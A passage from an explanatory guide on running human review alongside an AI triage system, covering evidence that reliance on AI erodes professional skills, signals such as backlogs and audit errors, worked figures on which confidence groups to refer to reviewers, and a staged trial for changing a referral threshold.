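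This does not directly contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also did not count smaller polyps, and its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about 5 points. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it over three years in Japan. Detection without AI did not decline, but improvement from experience over such a long period could have masked a loss.

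All three colonoscopy studies concern support, but triage could have a stronger effect on skills because reviewers no longer see the routine cases. The nearest example, described in Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*, is a study of accountants whose firm had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When the software was removed, many had forgotten how to do certain routine tasks. New staff may never learn those tasks. The same article reports an experiment by Anthropic in which software engineers who did a coding task with AI scored 50% on a later quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who worked without AI.

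An operator can keep reviewers in practice by giving them some of the cases the AI would normally decide. The audit sample already does this, since 100 audits a day gives each of the 20 reviewers about five. The reviewers' results on these cases also show how well the team could take over if the AI had to be switched off.

### From a signal to a response

No single measurement settles what to do, because most signals have several possible causes.

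| Signal | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Growing backlog | More cases, slower reviews or absent staff | Lower the referral rate where reviews add least; add reviewers if the backlog persists |
| Rising referral rate at the same threshold | Harder or new cases; a change in the AI's scores | Run old cases through the AI again; recalibrate it if its scores have moved; add reviewers if the cases are harder |
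| Falling accuracy on seeded cases | Tiredness, haste, new staff, unclear rules or lost practice | Retrain reviewers or lighten their load; lower the rate where they no longer beat the AI |
| More errors in the audit sample | The AI has got worse, or a new kind of case fools it | Raise the rate for the affected cases; stop automating them if the errors are serious or the AI makes them with high confidence |

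When reviewers become less accurate, the right response may be to send them fewer cases, as in the earlier example of late-morning fatigue. Suppose the operator has enough staff to refer both the low- and medium-confidence groups, and reviewers then become 5 points less accurate in every group while the AI stays the same.

| Cases referred | Mistakes a day before | Mistakes a day after |
|---|---|---|
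| None | 840 | 840 |
| Low | 690 | 740 |
| Low and medium | 630 | 780 |
| All | 840 | 1,340 |

The best of these policies is now to refer only the low-confidence group. In the medium group, reviewers are right on 83% of cases and the AI on 85%, so returning those 2,000 cases to the AI prevents 40 mistakes a day. It also cuts the reviewers' workload by two thirds, which may restore their accuracy if overwork caused the fall.

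Before referring fewer cases, the operator must check that the AI has not become less accurate too. If a new kind of fraud had cut the reviewers' accuracy in the medium group to 83% and the AI's to 75%, each review would be worth more than before, and the operator should keep referring cases in that group.

Seeded cases are most useful where reviewers are only slightly more accurate than the AI. Reviewers' accuracy could fall by almost 15 points in the low-confidence group before referral stopped helping, but by only 3 points in the medium-confidence group. Detecting a fall from 88% to 83% in the medium group takes about 290 seeded cases, and detecting a fall to the break-even point of 85% takes about 775. An operator who seeded only low-confidence cases could miss a fall in the medium group large enough that referral no longer helped there.

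### Changing a threshold safely

A new threshold affects only the cases between it and the old one, so a trial can concentrate on those. Suppose the operator wants to return the medium-confidence group to the AI:

1. Run the new threshold in the background for a week or two without acting on it, and count the cases that would move. This is how researchers at the two London breast-screening services found that the AI's thresholds needed adjusting.
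2. Write down the expected result and the conditions for going back. Here the AI should be wrong on about 15% of the group.
3. Let the AI decide a random 10% of the group, or 200 cases a day, while reviewers keep the rest. Change nothing else during the trial.
4. Audit 30 of the 200 each day. It takes about 340 audits, or 12 working days, to detect an error rate of 20% instead of 15%.
5. Return to the old threshold if the audits find more than about 61 mistakes in 340, or a single mistake of a kind the operator has ruled out in advance. Otherwise extend the change in steps.

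The trial limits the damage if the operator is wrong. If the AI were really wrong on 20% of these cases, compared with 17% for reviewers, the trial would add about 6 mistakes a day, whereas moving the whole group at once would add 60. Recording the threshold used for each case also lets reviewers reopen the trial's decisions.

A trial that raises the referral rate needs different checks. The operator has to measure reviewers on the newly referred cases, which the AI used to decide, and watch whether the queue grows. A trial on a random 10% of cases may not reveal a capacity problem that appears only at full scale, so the operator should raise the rate in steps too.

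Restoring the old threshold also requires about 33 reviewers to handle the 2,000 medium-confidence cases at 85% utilisation. If the operator dismisses or reassigns them as soon as the trial begins, going back will only create a backlog. During the trial they can do audits, second reviews and retraining, and remain available if the cases have to return to human review.
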